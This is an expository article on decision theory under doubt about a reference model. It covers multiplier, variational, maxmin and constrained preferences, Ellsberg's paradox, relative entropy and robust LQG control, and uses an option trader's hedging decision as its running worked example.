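# Decisions under doubt about the reference model: multiplier and smooth ambiguity preferences, and their effect on hedging

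## Reference models, ambiguity and two meanings of hedging

Multiplier preferences and smooth ambiguity preferences describe mathematically how people choose when they have a probability model but do not fully trust it. Someone with multiplier preferences considers every alternative to the model but penalizes those far from it. Someone with smooth ambiguity preferences starts from several candidate models and averages over them with a concave function, which gives the unfavourable ones extra influence. Both belong to decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, and economists apply them to saving and investment. Multiplier preferences grew out of control theory, where engineers design feedback rules for systems they can describe only approximately.

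Standard theory represents the decision maker's beliefs with a single probability distribution. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) point out in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* that the theory cannot represent how confident the decision maker is in that distribution.

### A trader with an approximate model

Suppose a trader has sold an option on a share, and the coming month will be either calm or turbulent. Decision theorists call these possibilities states. The trader earns $40,000 in a calm month and loses $40,000 in a turbulent one. The trader can also buy a second option, which loses $42,000 in a calm month and gains $38,000 in a turbulent one. An act is a choice described by what it pays in each state, so each row of this table is an act.

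| Act | Calm | Turbulent | Expected payoff if turbulence has probability 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sold option, unhedged | +40,000 | −40,000 | +8,000 | 0 | −8,000 |
| Hold only the second option | −42,000 | +38,000 | −10,000 | −2,000 | +6,000 |
| Hold both | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |

The trader has used past prices to fit a volatility model, a statistical description of how much the share price moves. Under this model, a turbulent month has a probability of 50%. The model, written q, is the trader's reference model. It is the best available approximation, but the trader does not assume it is true.

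Expected utility theory ranks an act f by its average utility over the states s, Σ q(s)·u(f(s)), where u measures how much the decision maker values each payoff. A concave u makes the decision maker averse to risk. This example excludes risk aversion by setting u equal to the payoff in dollars. The trader then leaves the position unhedged, because an expected payoff of zero is better than a certain loss of $2,000.

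That ranking reverses once the probability of turbulence passes 52.5%, and few people who fit volatility models would claim to know that probability to within two and a half percentage points.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

*Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026), a study of climate policy, separates three layers of uncertainty, all of which the trader faces. Risk is uncertainty within a model. Even if the 50% figure is right, the trader does not know which kind of month will come.

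Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several candidate models is right. For example, the trader might get a probability of 40% from a model fitted to ten years of prices and 60% from one fitted to the last year, and not know which to believe. A trader who follows expected utility theory puts weights on the two models (the second-order prior) and averages them into one predictive distribution. With equal weights, this again gives a probability of 50%. The trader then acts as if 50% were a known frequency, and the disagreement between the models has no further effect on any choice.

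Misspecification is the possibility that none of the candidate models is right. For example, the share might jump overnight in a way that neither fitted model allows for. Ghirri and colleagues note that this makes even the weights hard to interpret. If both models may be wrong, a weight of one half cannot mean "this model is correct with probability one half". They suggest reading it as the belief that this model is the best approximation among the candidates.

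In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent make much the same distinction in statistical terms. They treat doubt about the weights as doubt about a prior, and doubt about each model as doubt about a likelihood. They argue that a decision maker may well have both and should be able to express them separately.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg gave reasons to think that many people do not treat an averaged 50% like a known 50%. He imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. The known urn has exactly 50 of each colour. The unknown urn may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour, and nothing otherwise.

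Most of the people Ellsberg informally asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black.

No single probability fits these choices. Let r be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red means r is below one half. Preferring it for a bet on black means 1 − r is below one half, so r is above one half. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because whatever the utility function, a higher chance of winning raises the expected utility of the bet for anyone who would rather have $100 than nothing.

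Ellsberg's other example uses only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black. If a $100 prize for yellow is added to both bets, many of the same people switch and prefer "black or yellow", which is known to cover 60 of the 90 balls, to "red or yellow". This switch violates the sure-thing principle, a central axiom in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, under which a payoff that two acts share should not affect how a person ranks them. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after being shown the conflict. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), reports that laboratory studies have since found the same aversion to unknown odds in students, executives and actuaries.

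The unknown urn is close to a pure case of ambiguity because it has 101 possible compositions, each of them a model, and one must be right. The trader has no guarantee that any of the models under consideration is right, so the urns illustrate ambiguity much better than misspecification.

A well-known objection, which goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, is that bettors have no reason to pay extra for the known urn, because they can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown one. Their chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Marinacci answer that this argument depends on the symmetry of the colours, and that most real problems have no such symmetry. This seems right for the trader, since calm and turbulent months are not symmetric and no one can take either side of the market on the same terms (in the table, switching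 sides costs $2,000).

### Two rules for a decision maker with many models

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the urn choices by supposing that people have too little information to settle on one distribution. They keep a whole set C of distributions and judge each act by its expected utility under the worst one:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s)·u(f(s))

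These are maxmin preferences. If C contains every probability of red between 40% and 60%, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth $40, against $50 for the known urn, and the paradox disappears. The worst-case model depends on the act, since the probability of red that minimises the bet's value is 40% for a bet on red and 60% for a bet on black. With the same range for the probability of turbulence, the trader values the unhedged position at −$8,000 and the hedged one at −$2,000, and so buys the second option.

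The set has a hard edge, though. A 60% chance of turbulence counts just as fully as the reference model's 50%, while 61% does not count at all. Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the edge with a cost c(p) for each model:

V(f) = min over all p of [ Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) + c(p) ]

The cost function is convex and has a minimum of zero. A cost of zero inside C and infinity outside it reproduces the maxmin rule. Less extreme costs let the trader take a distant model into account without treating it the same as the reference model.

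For instance, suppose the cost rises linearly from zero at 50% to $3,000 at 40% and 60%, and is infinite beyond. The unhedged position is now worth −8,000 + 3,000 = −$5,000, still worse than the hedged −$2,000. Higher costs represent less doubt about the reference model. If the cost at 60% is $10,000, the sum there is +$2,000, so the minimum is zero, at the reference model, and the trader again leaves the position unhedged.

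### Relative entropy

A cost function needs some measure of how far one model lies from another. Multiplier preferences use relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a penalty parameter. The relative entropy of a model p to the reference model q is the average log likelihood ratio between them, taken under p:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s)·ln[ p(s)/q(s) ]

For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, compared with a fair one, the two logarithms are ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. Weighting them by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a relative entropy of 0.109 − 0.089, or about 0.020. For a 90/10 coin, the relative entropy to the fair coin is 0.368, about eighteen times as much, so the measure grows much faster than the gap between the probabilities. It is zero only when the models agree. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order matters. The relative entropy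 of the fair coin to the 90/10 coin is 0.511, not 0.368.

Relative entropy measures how quickly evidence against the reference model accumulates. If the 60/40 coin is the true one, each toss adds 0.020 on average to the log likelihood ratio in its favour. A hundred tosses add about 2, which corresponds to odds of roughly 7.5 to 1. The trader sees one month at a time, so a hundred observations take more than eight years, and the calculation assumes that the months are independent. The case for doubt looks stronger still at 52.5%, the probability at which the trader's decision flips. The relative entropy there is only 0.00125, so a hundred months would add about 0.13 on average, which means that a model can reverse the trader's choice and still be practically indistinguishable from the reference model.

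Relative entropy does not change if the trader describes the states by variance instead of volatility. Hansen and Sargent list this kind of invariance among the attractions of the family of measures that includes relative entropy. But relative entropy becomes infinite whenever p gives positive probability to something that q rules out. If a trader's reference model makes overnight jumps impossible, a relative entropy penalty does not protect the trader against them, however small the penalty parameter.

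### What "hedging" means

In finance, hedging means trading an instrument against an exposure. The trader who buys one unit of the second option for each option sold has a hedge ratio of one. The textbook reason to hedge is risk aversion, and this explanation works when everyone knows the probabilities.

In decision theory, hedging means mixing two acts so that their payoffs offset across states. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g pays what f pays with known probability α and what g pays with probability 1 − α. If f is the bet on red from the unknown urn and g is the bet on black, their half-and-half mixture wins $100 with probability one half whether the ball is red or black, so the chance of winning does not depend on the contents of the urn.

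David Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) made a liking for such mixtures into an axiom called uncertainty aversion. Under this axiom, a person who is indifferent between f and g finds any mixture of them at least as good as either one. This has become the usual definition of ambiguity aversion, although Machina and Siniscalchi caution that not everyone agrees on what ambiguity aversion is, or even what ambiguity is.

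Under expected utility theory, a person never strictly prefers a mixture of two equally good acts to either act alone, because the independence axiom implies that all three are equally good. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. They keep independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which pays the same in every state and so cannot offset anything. From this weaker axiom, uncertainty aversion and some standard conditions, they derive the maxmin rule. Gilboa and Marinacci report that if a person with maxmin preferences never gains from a half-and-half mixture of equally good acts, then the set C contains just one model and the person is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

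The mixture resembles Raiffa's coin toss, but in the axiom the randomising comes after the state is settled. Someone who tosses the coin first ends up with a bet on a single colour, worth $40 under the maxmin rule whichever way the coin lands. Whether the order should matter is disputed. A person who thinks it does can accept Raiffa's arithmetic and still prefer the known urn.

The preference for mixtures gives the trader a motive to hedge in the financial sense. Because the trader's utility equals the dollar payoff, a half-and-half mixture of the two options is worth the same as holding half of each, and holding both in full doubles the scale. As the probability of turbulence goes from 40% to 60%, the expected payoff of the sold option falls by $16,000 and that of the second option rises by the same amount, so together they lose $2,000 under every model. The trader is risk-neutral, and the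 second option loses money on average under the reference model. But under the maxmin rule, with the probability of turbulence anywhere from 40% to 60%, the trader would accept a certain loss of up to $8,000 to eliminate the exposure.

However, the axiom does not determine how much to hedge. It concerns free mixtures of acts that the decision maker already ranks equally, whereas the trader has to pay for the second option. The offset in the table is also perfect by construction. A real instrument tracks the exposure only loosely, and the trader's estimate of how closely comes from the same doubtful model. If the trader trusts that estimate least, the same aversion to uncertainty can be a reason for a smaller hedge.

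## Multiplier preferences: penalising departures from the reference model

To get from a taste for hedging to the size of a hedge, the trader needs a definite cost function. In *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), Hansen and Sargent took one from control theory. The cost of a model is its relative entropy to the reference model, multiplied by a penalty parameter θ, so that an act f has the value

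V(f) = min over all p of [ Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) + θ·R(p‖q) ]

Someone who ranks acts this way has multiplier preferences. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes the minimisation as a game against an imaginary, malevolent opponent. The decision maker chooses an act, and the opponent then chooses a model. The opponent can choose any model but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of its entropy relative to q, so a large θ keeps the chosen model close to q. The decision maker does not have to believe the opponent exists to use the game to find where a plan is fragile and to bound how badly it can do.

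### Finding the worst-case model

Suppose there are finitely many states, all with positive probability under q, and write u(s) for the utility of f in state s. Hansen and Sargent solve problems of this kind with a Lagrangian, which adds a term κ·(Σ p(s) − 1) so that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(s) to zero gives

u(s) + θ·ln[ p(s)/q(s) ] + θ + κ = 0

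Only the first two terms differ from state to state. So ln[p(s)/q(s)] equals −u(s)/θ plus a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities sum to one. The worst-case model is therefore

p\*(s) = q(s)·exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s)·exp(−u(s)/θ)

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The lower the utility in a state, the more the tilt raises its probability relative to the others. If one state is worse than another by θ units of utility (utils), its odds relative to the other go up by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

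To find the value, take the logarithm of the tilt: ln[p\*(s)/q(s)] = −u(s)/θ − ln Z. Averaging this under p\* and multiplying by θ gives the penalty, which is −Σ p\*(s)·u(s) − θ·ln Z. Its first part cancels the expected utility under p\*, and what remains is

V(f) = −θ·ln Σ q(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/θ)

Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short check that p\* is the minimum, which a zero derivative alone does not prove. For any model p, the sum of expected utility and penalty exceeds its value at p\* by exactly θ·R(p‖p\*), which is positive unless p equals p\*.

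So a search over every possible model reduces to a single average under the reference model. This equality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, makes multiplier preferences so easy to use. The value also guarantees that, under any model p, the expected utility of f is at least V(f) − θ·R(p‖q).

### A bet and its opposite

Suppose a bet pays 1 util if some event happens and 0 if it does not, the reference probability of the event is one half, and θ = 1. The tilt multiplies the probability of winning by exp(−1) = 0.368 and the probability of losing by 1. Z is then 0.184 + 0.5 = 0.684, the worst-case probability of winning is 0.184/0.684 = 0.269, and the value of the bet is −ln 0.684 = 0.380. The two parts of the original formula, expected utility under the worst-case model (0.269) and relative entropy (0.111), also add up to 0.380.

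The opposite bet, which pays 1 if the event does not happen, is also worth 0.380, but its worst-case model gives the event a probability of 0.731. The decision maker cannot hold both views of the same event, so reading either as a belief is a mistake. Hansen and Sargent make this point about worst-case priors.

An equal mixture of the two bets gives an expected 0.5 utils whatever happens. No change of model can lower this expectation, so the mixture's value is 0.5. It is worth 0.120 more than either bet alone, which reflects the taste for hedging that Schmeidler's axiom describes. Partial hedges also help. A mixture with three quarters of the weight on the first bet is worth 0.469, so moving a quarter of the weight to the second bet achieves about three quarters of the possible gain.

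### Large and small penalties

The trader's utility equals the payoff in dollars, so θ is in dollars too. For the unhedged position, which earns or loses $40,000 with reference odds of one half, different penalties give these values:

| θ | Worst-case probability of turbulence | Value of the unhedged position | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 | 50.5% | −$200 | −$200 |
| $400,000 | 55.0% | −$1,997 | −$2,000 |
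| $40,000 | 88.1% | −$17,351 | −$20,000 |
| $4,000 | almost 100% | −$37,227 | −$200,000 |

As θ grows without limit, the tilt disappears and the value approaches expected utility under q. As θ shrinks towards zero, the value approaches the worst payoff that has positive probability under q, here −$40,000.

The full hedge costs $2,000 in every state, and the trader buys it once θ falls below about $399,000. At that point the worst-case probability of turbulence is 55%, although a trader who simply believed the probability was 52.5% would already be indifferent between hedging and not hedging. The two probabilities differ because, at 55%, the position loses $4,000 on average, but the penalty on the opponent's distortion offsets about half of that loss.

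The last column is an approximation for small stakes. If the payoffs vary little compared with θ, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

V(f) ≈ mean − variance/(2θ)

with both the mean and the variance taken under q. For the bet above this gives 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, close to the exact 0.380. The formula is exact when utility has a normal distribution. It also appears in the continuous-time problems of Hansen and colleagues, where the uncertainty over any one instant is tiny. There the decision maker deducts the local variance of the value still to come, divided by 2θ. For large stakes the approximation fails badly, as the bottom row shows, where it puts the position far below its worst possible payoff.

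The next term in the expansion depends on skewness, which matters to option sellers. A position that earns 1 util with probability 0.9 and loses 9 with probability 0.1 has the same mean (0) and variance (9) as its mirror image, which loses 1 with probability 0.9 and gains 9 with probability 0.1. With θ = 10, the approximation therefore gives −0.45 for both, but the exact values are −0.59 for the position with the rare large loss and −0.35 for the one with the rare large gain.

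If losses are unbounded and large ones are not rare enough under q, the average of exp(−u/θ) can be infinite, which makes the value minus infinity. Hansen and Sargent's 2001 article therefore allows only penalties large enough to keep the problem finite.

### A fixed entropy budget

The same article pairs the penalty with a different limit on the opponent. The opponent pays nothing, but may not go beyond a fixed amount of relative entropy η:

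V(f) = min over all p with R(p‖q) ≤ η of Σ p(s)·u(f(s))

These are constraint preferences. They are a special case of maxmin preferences in which the set C contains every model within η of the reference model. The penalty parameter returns as the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, that is, the rate at which worst-case expected utility falls as the budget grows. Writing V_θ for the multiplier value, the constraint value is

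max over θ ≥ 0 of [ V_θ(f) − θ·η ]

With relative entropy limited to 0.111, the bet has the same worst-case model as before, a 0.269 chance of winning, and the maximising θ is 1. The constraint value is 0.269 rather than 0.380 because it does not include the entropy penalty of 0.111 that is added under multiplier preferences.

Hansen and Sargent prove that for every constraint problem there is some θ at which the multiplier problem has the same solution, and that the reverse holds under further conditions. Someone who saw only the chosen plan could not tell which problem produced it. But the underlying preferences differ, because for a given budget no single θ makes them rank every plan alike. Their indifference curves are tangent at the common solution.

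The two kinds of preferences respond differently when the stakes double, so that the bet pays 2 utils or 0. With a fixed budget, the worst-case chance of winning stays at 0.269 and the bet's value doubles to 0.538. With θ fixed at 1, the worst-case chance falls to 0.119 and the value rises only from 0.380 to 0.566. A person with these multiplier preferences therefore prefers the original bet to a sure 0.35 utils, but prefers a sure 0.70 to the doubled bet. Under constraint preferences, doubling the stakes never reverses a choice in this way.

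This growing pessimism is awkward if θ is meant to measure the strength of the evidence for q, since a trader who doubles a position learns nothing new about next month. A fixed budget fits that interpretation better, but it is harder to compute with, and over several periods it can make plans inconsistent unless the decision maker keeps track of the remaining budget. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, attributes the wider use of multiplier preferences in applied work to their tractability.

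### Strzalecki's axioms

Tractability alone would be a weak reason to think that anyone has these preferences. When Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced variational preferences, they treated the relative entropy version as an analytical convenience. They compared it to the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use largely because it is easy to handle, and doubted that any behaviourally significant axiom would single it out.

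Strzalecki showed that a very familiar axiom does so, namely Savage's sure-thing principle. In this setting, each act pays a lottery with known odds in each state (for example, "if the month is turbulent, toss a fair coin for $100"). A constant lottery is one that the act pays in every state. Strzalecki uses eight axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. |
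| Weak certainty independence | Suppose f and g are each mixed, in the same proportion, with a constant lottery. Replacing that lottery with another constant one does not change which mixture the person prefers. |
| Continuity | Preferences do not jump as the mixing weights change slightly. |
| Monotonicity | An act whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. |
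| Nondegeneracy | The person strictly prefers some act to some other act. |
| Weak monotone continuity | If f is strictly better than g, it stays better after a constant lottery replaces its payoff on a small enough event. |
| Sure-thing principle | If two acts pay the same on some event, what they pay there does not affect their ranking. |

The first six axioms characterise variational preferences. Weak monotone continuity is a technical condition that adds no restriction when there are finitely many states. Strzalecki proved that if at least three separate events matter to the person, all eight axioms hold exactly when the person has multiplier preferences. Choices then determine q uniquely, and they determine θ once the scale of u is fixed. For example, measuring utility in cents instead of dollars multiplies θ by 100.

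None of the axioms mentions relative entropy, so it may seem surprising that they lead to it. The proof combines two facts:

- With the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that the person ranks acts by Σ q(s)·φ(u(f(s))) for some increasing function φ. These are second-order expected utility preferences. The person works out the expected utility of the lottery in each state, transforms it with φ, and averages over the states.
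- Variational preferences do not change when every payoff of both acts rises by the same number of utils, k. For φ this means that φ(x + k) must equal a(k)·φ(x) + b(k) for every x and k, where a(k) and b(k) depend only on k.

Only straight lines and exponentials satisfy that equation. Uncertainty aversion rules out the convex exponentials, which leaves expected utility (straight-line φ) and φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ). The Donsker–Varadhan formula turns the exponential average into a minimum with a relative entropy penalty. Multiplier preferences are therefore exactly the overlap between variational and second-order expected utility preferences. If relative entropy is replaced with another measure of distance, the person no longer has second-order expected utility preferences, and if the exponential is replaced with another curved φ, the preferences are no longer variational.

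Ellsberg's one-urn choices violate the sure-thing principle, so multiplier preferences cannot produce them if the states are the colours of the drawn ball. They can if the states are the possible compositions of the urn and each draw is a lottery with known odds. A bet on red then wins with probability one third in every state, while the odds of a bet on black vary with the composition. If q is symmetric between black and yellow, the person prefers to bet on red. When yellow is added to both bets, "black or yellow" has constant odds and "red or yellow" does not, so the preference switches, as Ellsberg reported. The predictions of multiplier preferences therefore depend on which part of the uncertainty the modeller treats as a lottery.

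### Telling distrust from risk aversion

If the acts contain no lotteries and simply pay an amount of money in each state, the solved formula ranks them by the average of −exp(−u/θ) under q. This is ordinary expected utility with a more concave utility function, an observation Strzalecki traces to work by Jacobson in 1973. It is the main objection to multiplier preferences, because distrust of the model then seems to explain no behaviour that expected utility doesn't already explain.

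Strzalecki (2008), a working-paper version of the same article, gives an example with two people. One has the utility function −exp(−x) and trusts the reference model completely, so θ is infinite. The other is risk-neutral, with the utility function x, and has θ = 1. They make identical choices among all acts of this kind. Similarly, a risk-neutral trader with θ = $400,000 buys the same hedges as one who fully trusts the volatility model and has a constant absolute risk aversion of 1/400,000 per dollar.

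An economist who estimates such a model needs an extra assumption to separate θ from the curvature of u. Conclusions about welfare also depend on that assumption, because only one of these traders would gain from having all doubt about the model removed.

Strzalecki replies that lotteries with known odds separate the two. Suppose each person in the example can win $1 by betting correctly on one of Ellsberg's urns, and both put the chance of red in the unknown urn at one half. The risk-averse person values a bet on either urn at 38 cents. The risk-neutral person who distrusts q values a bet on the known urn at 50 cents and a bet on the unknown urn at 38. The value of the known bet reveals the curvature of u, and the further drop for the unknown bet reveals θ. Strzalecki also derives multiplier preferences without objective odds, using two subjective sources of uncertainty, one of which the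 person dislikes more than the other.

This answers the charge that the distinction has no behavioural content. It helps less with market data, because people who trade shares and options rarely face a comparable bet with odds they trust. An economist who observes only hedges can infer the combined effect of θ and u, but needs other evidence to attribute part of it to distrust. The split still matters for predicting how behaviour changes with the evidence. Another ten years of data supporting q would be a reason to raise θ, but not to become less risk-averse.

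Hansen and colleagues treat the equivalence as an advantage. Distrust of a model, greater sensitivity to risk and pessimistic beliefs can all lead to the same decisions, and some of the resulting problems are easier to solve while others are easier to interpret.

### Ruling out some models and penalising the rest

A relative entropy penalty treats all errors alike. Two models at the same relative entropy from q cost the same, even if one contradicts something the decision maker is sure of. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, propose constrained multiplier preferences for researchers who trust some parts of a model more than others. They work with losses. In terms of utility, their criterion is

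V(f) = min over p in P of [ Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) + θ·R(p‖q) ]

where P is a set of models that contains q. Models outside P do not count at all, and models inside it count less the further they are from q.

In their running example, two teams carry out a randomised trial. The researcher is confident that the first team followed the protocol but less sure about the second. A pure constraint that fixed the distribution of the first team's data and left the second team's free would treat it as no less plausible that the second team invented all its data than that it followed the protocol. Adding the penalty lets the researcher worry about the second team without treating the two possibilities as equally plausible.

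To justify the combination, Andrews and colleagues start from a pure constraint preference with the set P and a pure multiplier preference with parameter θ. Under their Indirect Pareto axiom, the researcher strictly prefers an uncertain loss to a constant one exactly when both losses can be split into two parts so that the constraint preference favours the uncertain loss in one part and the multiplier preference favours it in the other. They prove that the axiom leads to the formula above.

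The criterion stays tractable when P consists of the models that satisfy certain averages. Let m(s) be a quantity that the decision maker is sure has an average of zero, such as the pricing error of a trusted forecast. The value is then

V(f) = max over β of −θ·ln Σ q(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/θ − β·m(s))

This value is the ordinary multiplier value of the act after adding θ·β·m(s) utils to its payoff in each state. The addition averages zero under every model in P, so it works like a fair side bet used as a hedge, and the decision maker values the act as if it came with the best such bet.

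For a small example, suppose a share price rises by 1, stays put or falls by 1, with reference probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Utility equals the payoff and θ = 1. With plain multiplier preferences, holding the share is worth −0.240. A trader who is certain that the expected price change is zero values it at 0, because every remaining model gives it an expected payoff of 0. Now consider a position that earns 1 if the price stays put and loses 1 if it moves either way, much like a sold option. It is worth −0.434 with or without the constraint, since its worst-case model raises the chances of a rise and a fall equally and so keeps the expected change at zero. The constraint removes doubt about the direction of the price and keeps doubt about the size of its moves. (In continuous time relative entropy does the reverse, allowing doubt about the average direction but not about volatility.)

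Extra doubt does not always change the decision. For estimation with squared-error loss, Andrews and colleagues find that maximum likelihood, the standard method for a trusted model, remains optimal in large samples if there are no constraints or if they apply only to the means of sample averages. Constraints on higher moments change the best estimate by a linear adjustment. The set P also reintroduces a sharp boundary, as in maxmin preferences, between models the trader considers and models the trader ignores. If the trader is wrong about the expected price change, no choice of θ protects against that mistake.

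## Robust control: the same penalty in feedback rules

The trader made a single choice, but engineers usually choose a feedback rule, a formula that sets the action in every period based on the current state of a system. A thermostat follows a feedback rule, and so does a central bank that raises interest rates by a set amount for each percentage point of inflation above its target. Errors in the model can build up under such a rule because each period starts from the state in which the previous one ended.

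### From exponential costs to doubt about the model

In the standard problem, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus a normally distributed shock. The controller (the person or device that chooses the action) tries to keep the squared state and the squared action small on average. If the controller observes the state exactly, the best rule is linear in the state and doesn't depend on how large the shocks are. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the controller can plan as if every future shock were zero.

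Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the average cost with the average of an exponential of the cost, which gives much more weight to rare outcomes with very high costs. The best rule was still linear, but it now depended on the variance of the shocks. Jacobson also showed that the same rules solve games without randomness. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson (1974), in *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise*, extended the problem to noisy measurements, and Peter Whittle later developed it into a general theory called risk-sensitive control. The same exponential appears in the solved formula for multiplier preferences, with cost in place of negative utility. But Jacobson assumed that the model was correct, so the exponential in his problem represents greater aversion to risk, not doubt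 about the model.

Control theorists found in practice that rules designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should have, so from the mid-1970s they built tools for designing rules that work across a set of nearby models (Hansen and Sargent, 2001, *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*). One result was H-infinity control, which assigns no probabilities to disturbances. It allows any sequence of disturbances and minimises the worst-case ratio of output energy (the sum of squared states and actions) to input energy (the sum of squared disturbances). Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, note that such a controller keeps the system stable under every allowed disturbance but can be overcautious.

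Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, combined the two approaches. In their model, disturbances are random, but the controller knows only that their distribution lies within a certain relative entropy of a nominal one. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, explains that relative entropy is attractive because it turns the worst-case problem into a risk-sensitive one, which engineers already knew how to solve even with noisy measurements. Hansen and Sargent then brought the method into economics, and *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) connected it to the maxmin rule.

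### One step of the game

A problem with one state variable and one period is enough to show how the method works. The next state is

x′ = ax + bu + c(ε + v)

where x is the current state, u is the action and ε is a shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The constants a, b and c measure how strongly the state persists, how much the action moves it and how large the shocks are. The term v is zero in the reference model. The imaginary opponent, who sees x and u, can set v to any number, which shifts the mean of the shock.

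The relative entropy of a normal distribution with mean v to one with mean 0 is ½v² when both have variance 1. So the penalty of θ per unit of entropy becomes a simple quadratic, and the controller and the opponent play

min over u, max over v of the average of ½[ q·(x′)² + r·u² ] − ½θ·v²

where q and r are the weights on missing the target and on using the action.

Write m = ax + bu for the next state that the reference model predicts. Averaging over ε turns (x′)² into (m + cv)² + c², and the last term is a constant that neither player can change. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives qc(m + cv) = θv, so the opponent chooses

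v = qc·m / (θ − qc²)

The shift is proportional to the predicted miss m. Putting it back into the objective, the terms that involve the next state collapse to

½·[ qθ/(θ − qc²) ]·m²

This is the cost of missing the target by m in an ordinary problem, except that qθ/(θ − qc²) has replaced q. The controller can therefore forget the opponent and solve the ordinary problem with the larger weight, written q̃:

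u = −[ a·b·q̃ / (r + b²·q̃) ]·x

When a system has many state variables, the weight is a matrix P, and the open-source economics library QuantEcon likewise replaces it with P + PC(θI − C′PC)⁻¹C′P, where C is the matrix version of c.

With all the constants equal to 1, the rules are:

| θ | Replacement for q | Rule | Opponent's shift v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no doubt) | 1 | u = −0.5x | 0 |
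| 3 | 1.5 | u = −0.6x | 0.2x |
| 1.5 | 3 | u = −0.75x | 0.5x |

The size of the shocks now matters. If c rises from 1 to 1.5, the rule for a controller with no doubt about the model stays at −0.5x, but the rule for θ = 3 goes from −0.6x to −0.8x. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, give the intuition that noise hides errors in the model, so the controller has most to fear from them where the noise is largest.

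An opponent free to choose any distribution would also raise the variance of the shock, by a factor of θ/(θ − qc²). This raises the expected cost by an amount that does not depend on u, so the rule stays the same. The same rule also minimises the average of exp(cost/θ), which is Jacobson's criterion.

A robust controller responds to forecasts exactly as an ordinary one does, but makes the forecasts with a distorted model, so one kind of certainty equivalence still holds. In each row of the table, the action is minus the next state expected under the worst-case model. For example, with θ = 3 the controller expects the next state to be x − 0.6x + 0.2x = 0.6x and sets u = −0.6x. Hansen and Sargent (2004) prove the general result in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*.

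### What the robust rule protects against

When the opponent sets v = 0.2x, the next state is 1.2x + u + ε. So the worst-case model for θ = 3 is an ordinary system with a = 1.2 instead of 1, and for θ = 1.5 it has a = 1.5. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen, in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*, show that in a class of such problems the worst case amounts to a change in the parameters of the nominal system. This requires that the opponent can respond to the state, because a wrong parameter has the same effect as a shock that moves with the state.

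The next table gives the expected cost of each rule for three true values of a, in multiples of x² and without the constant due to noise.

| Rule | True a = 0.5 | True a = 1 | True a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| −0.6x | 0.185 | 0.260 | 0.585 |
| −0.75x | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.563 |

If the reference model is right, the loss under the rule for θ = 3 is 4% higher than under the rule that is optimal for that model. If a is really 1.5, it is 6% lower. For θ = 1.5, the loss is 25% higher when the model is right and 10% lower when a is 1.5. Both robust rules do worse than the optimal rule for the reference model if the model is wrong in the other direction, so they protect only against deviations that persist more than expected.

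Larger examples have the same trade-off. Petersen simulates an unstable system with noisy measurements in which the action may have anywhere from half to one and a half times its nominal effect. The standard LQG controller does slightly better when the nominal model is exact, but the robust controller does much better over the whole range. Hansen and Sargent find a similar trade-off in Laurence Ball's model of monetary policy.

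### The breakdown point

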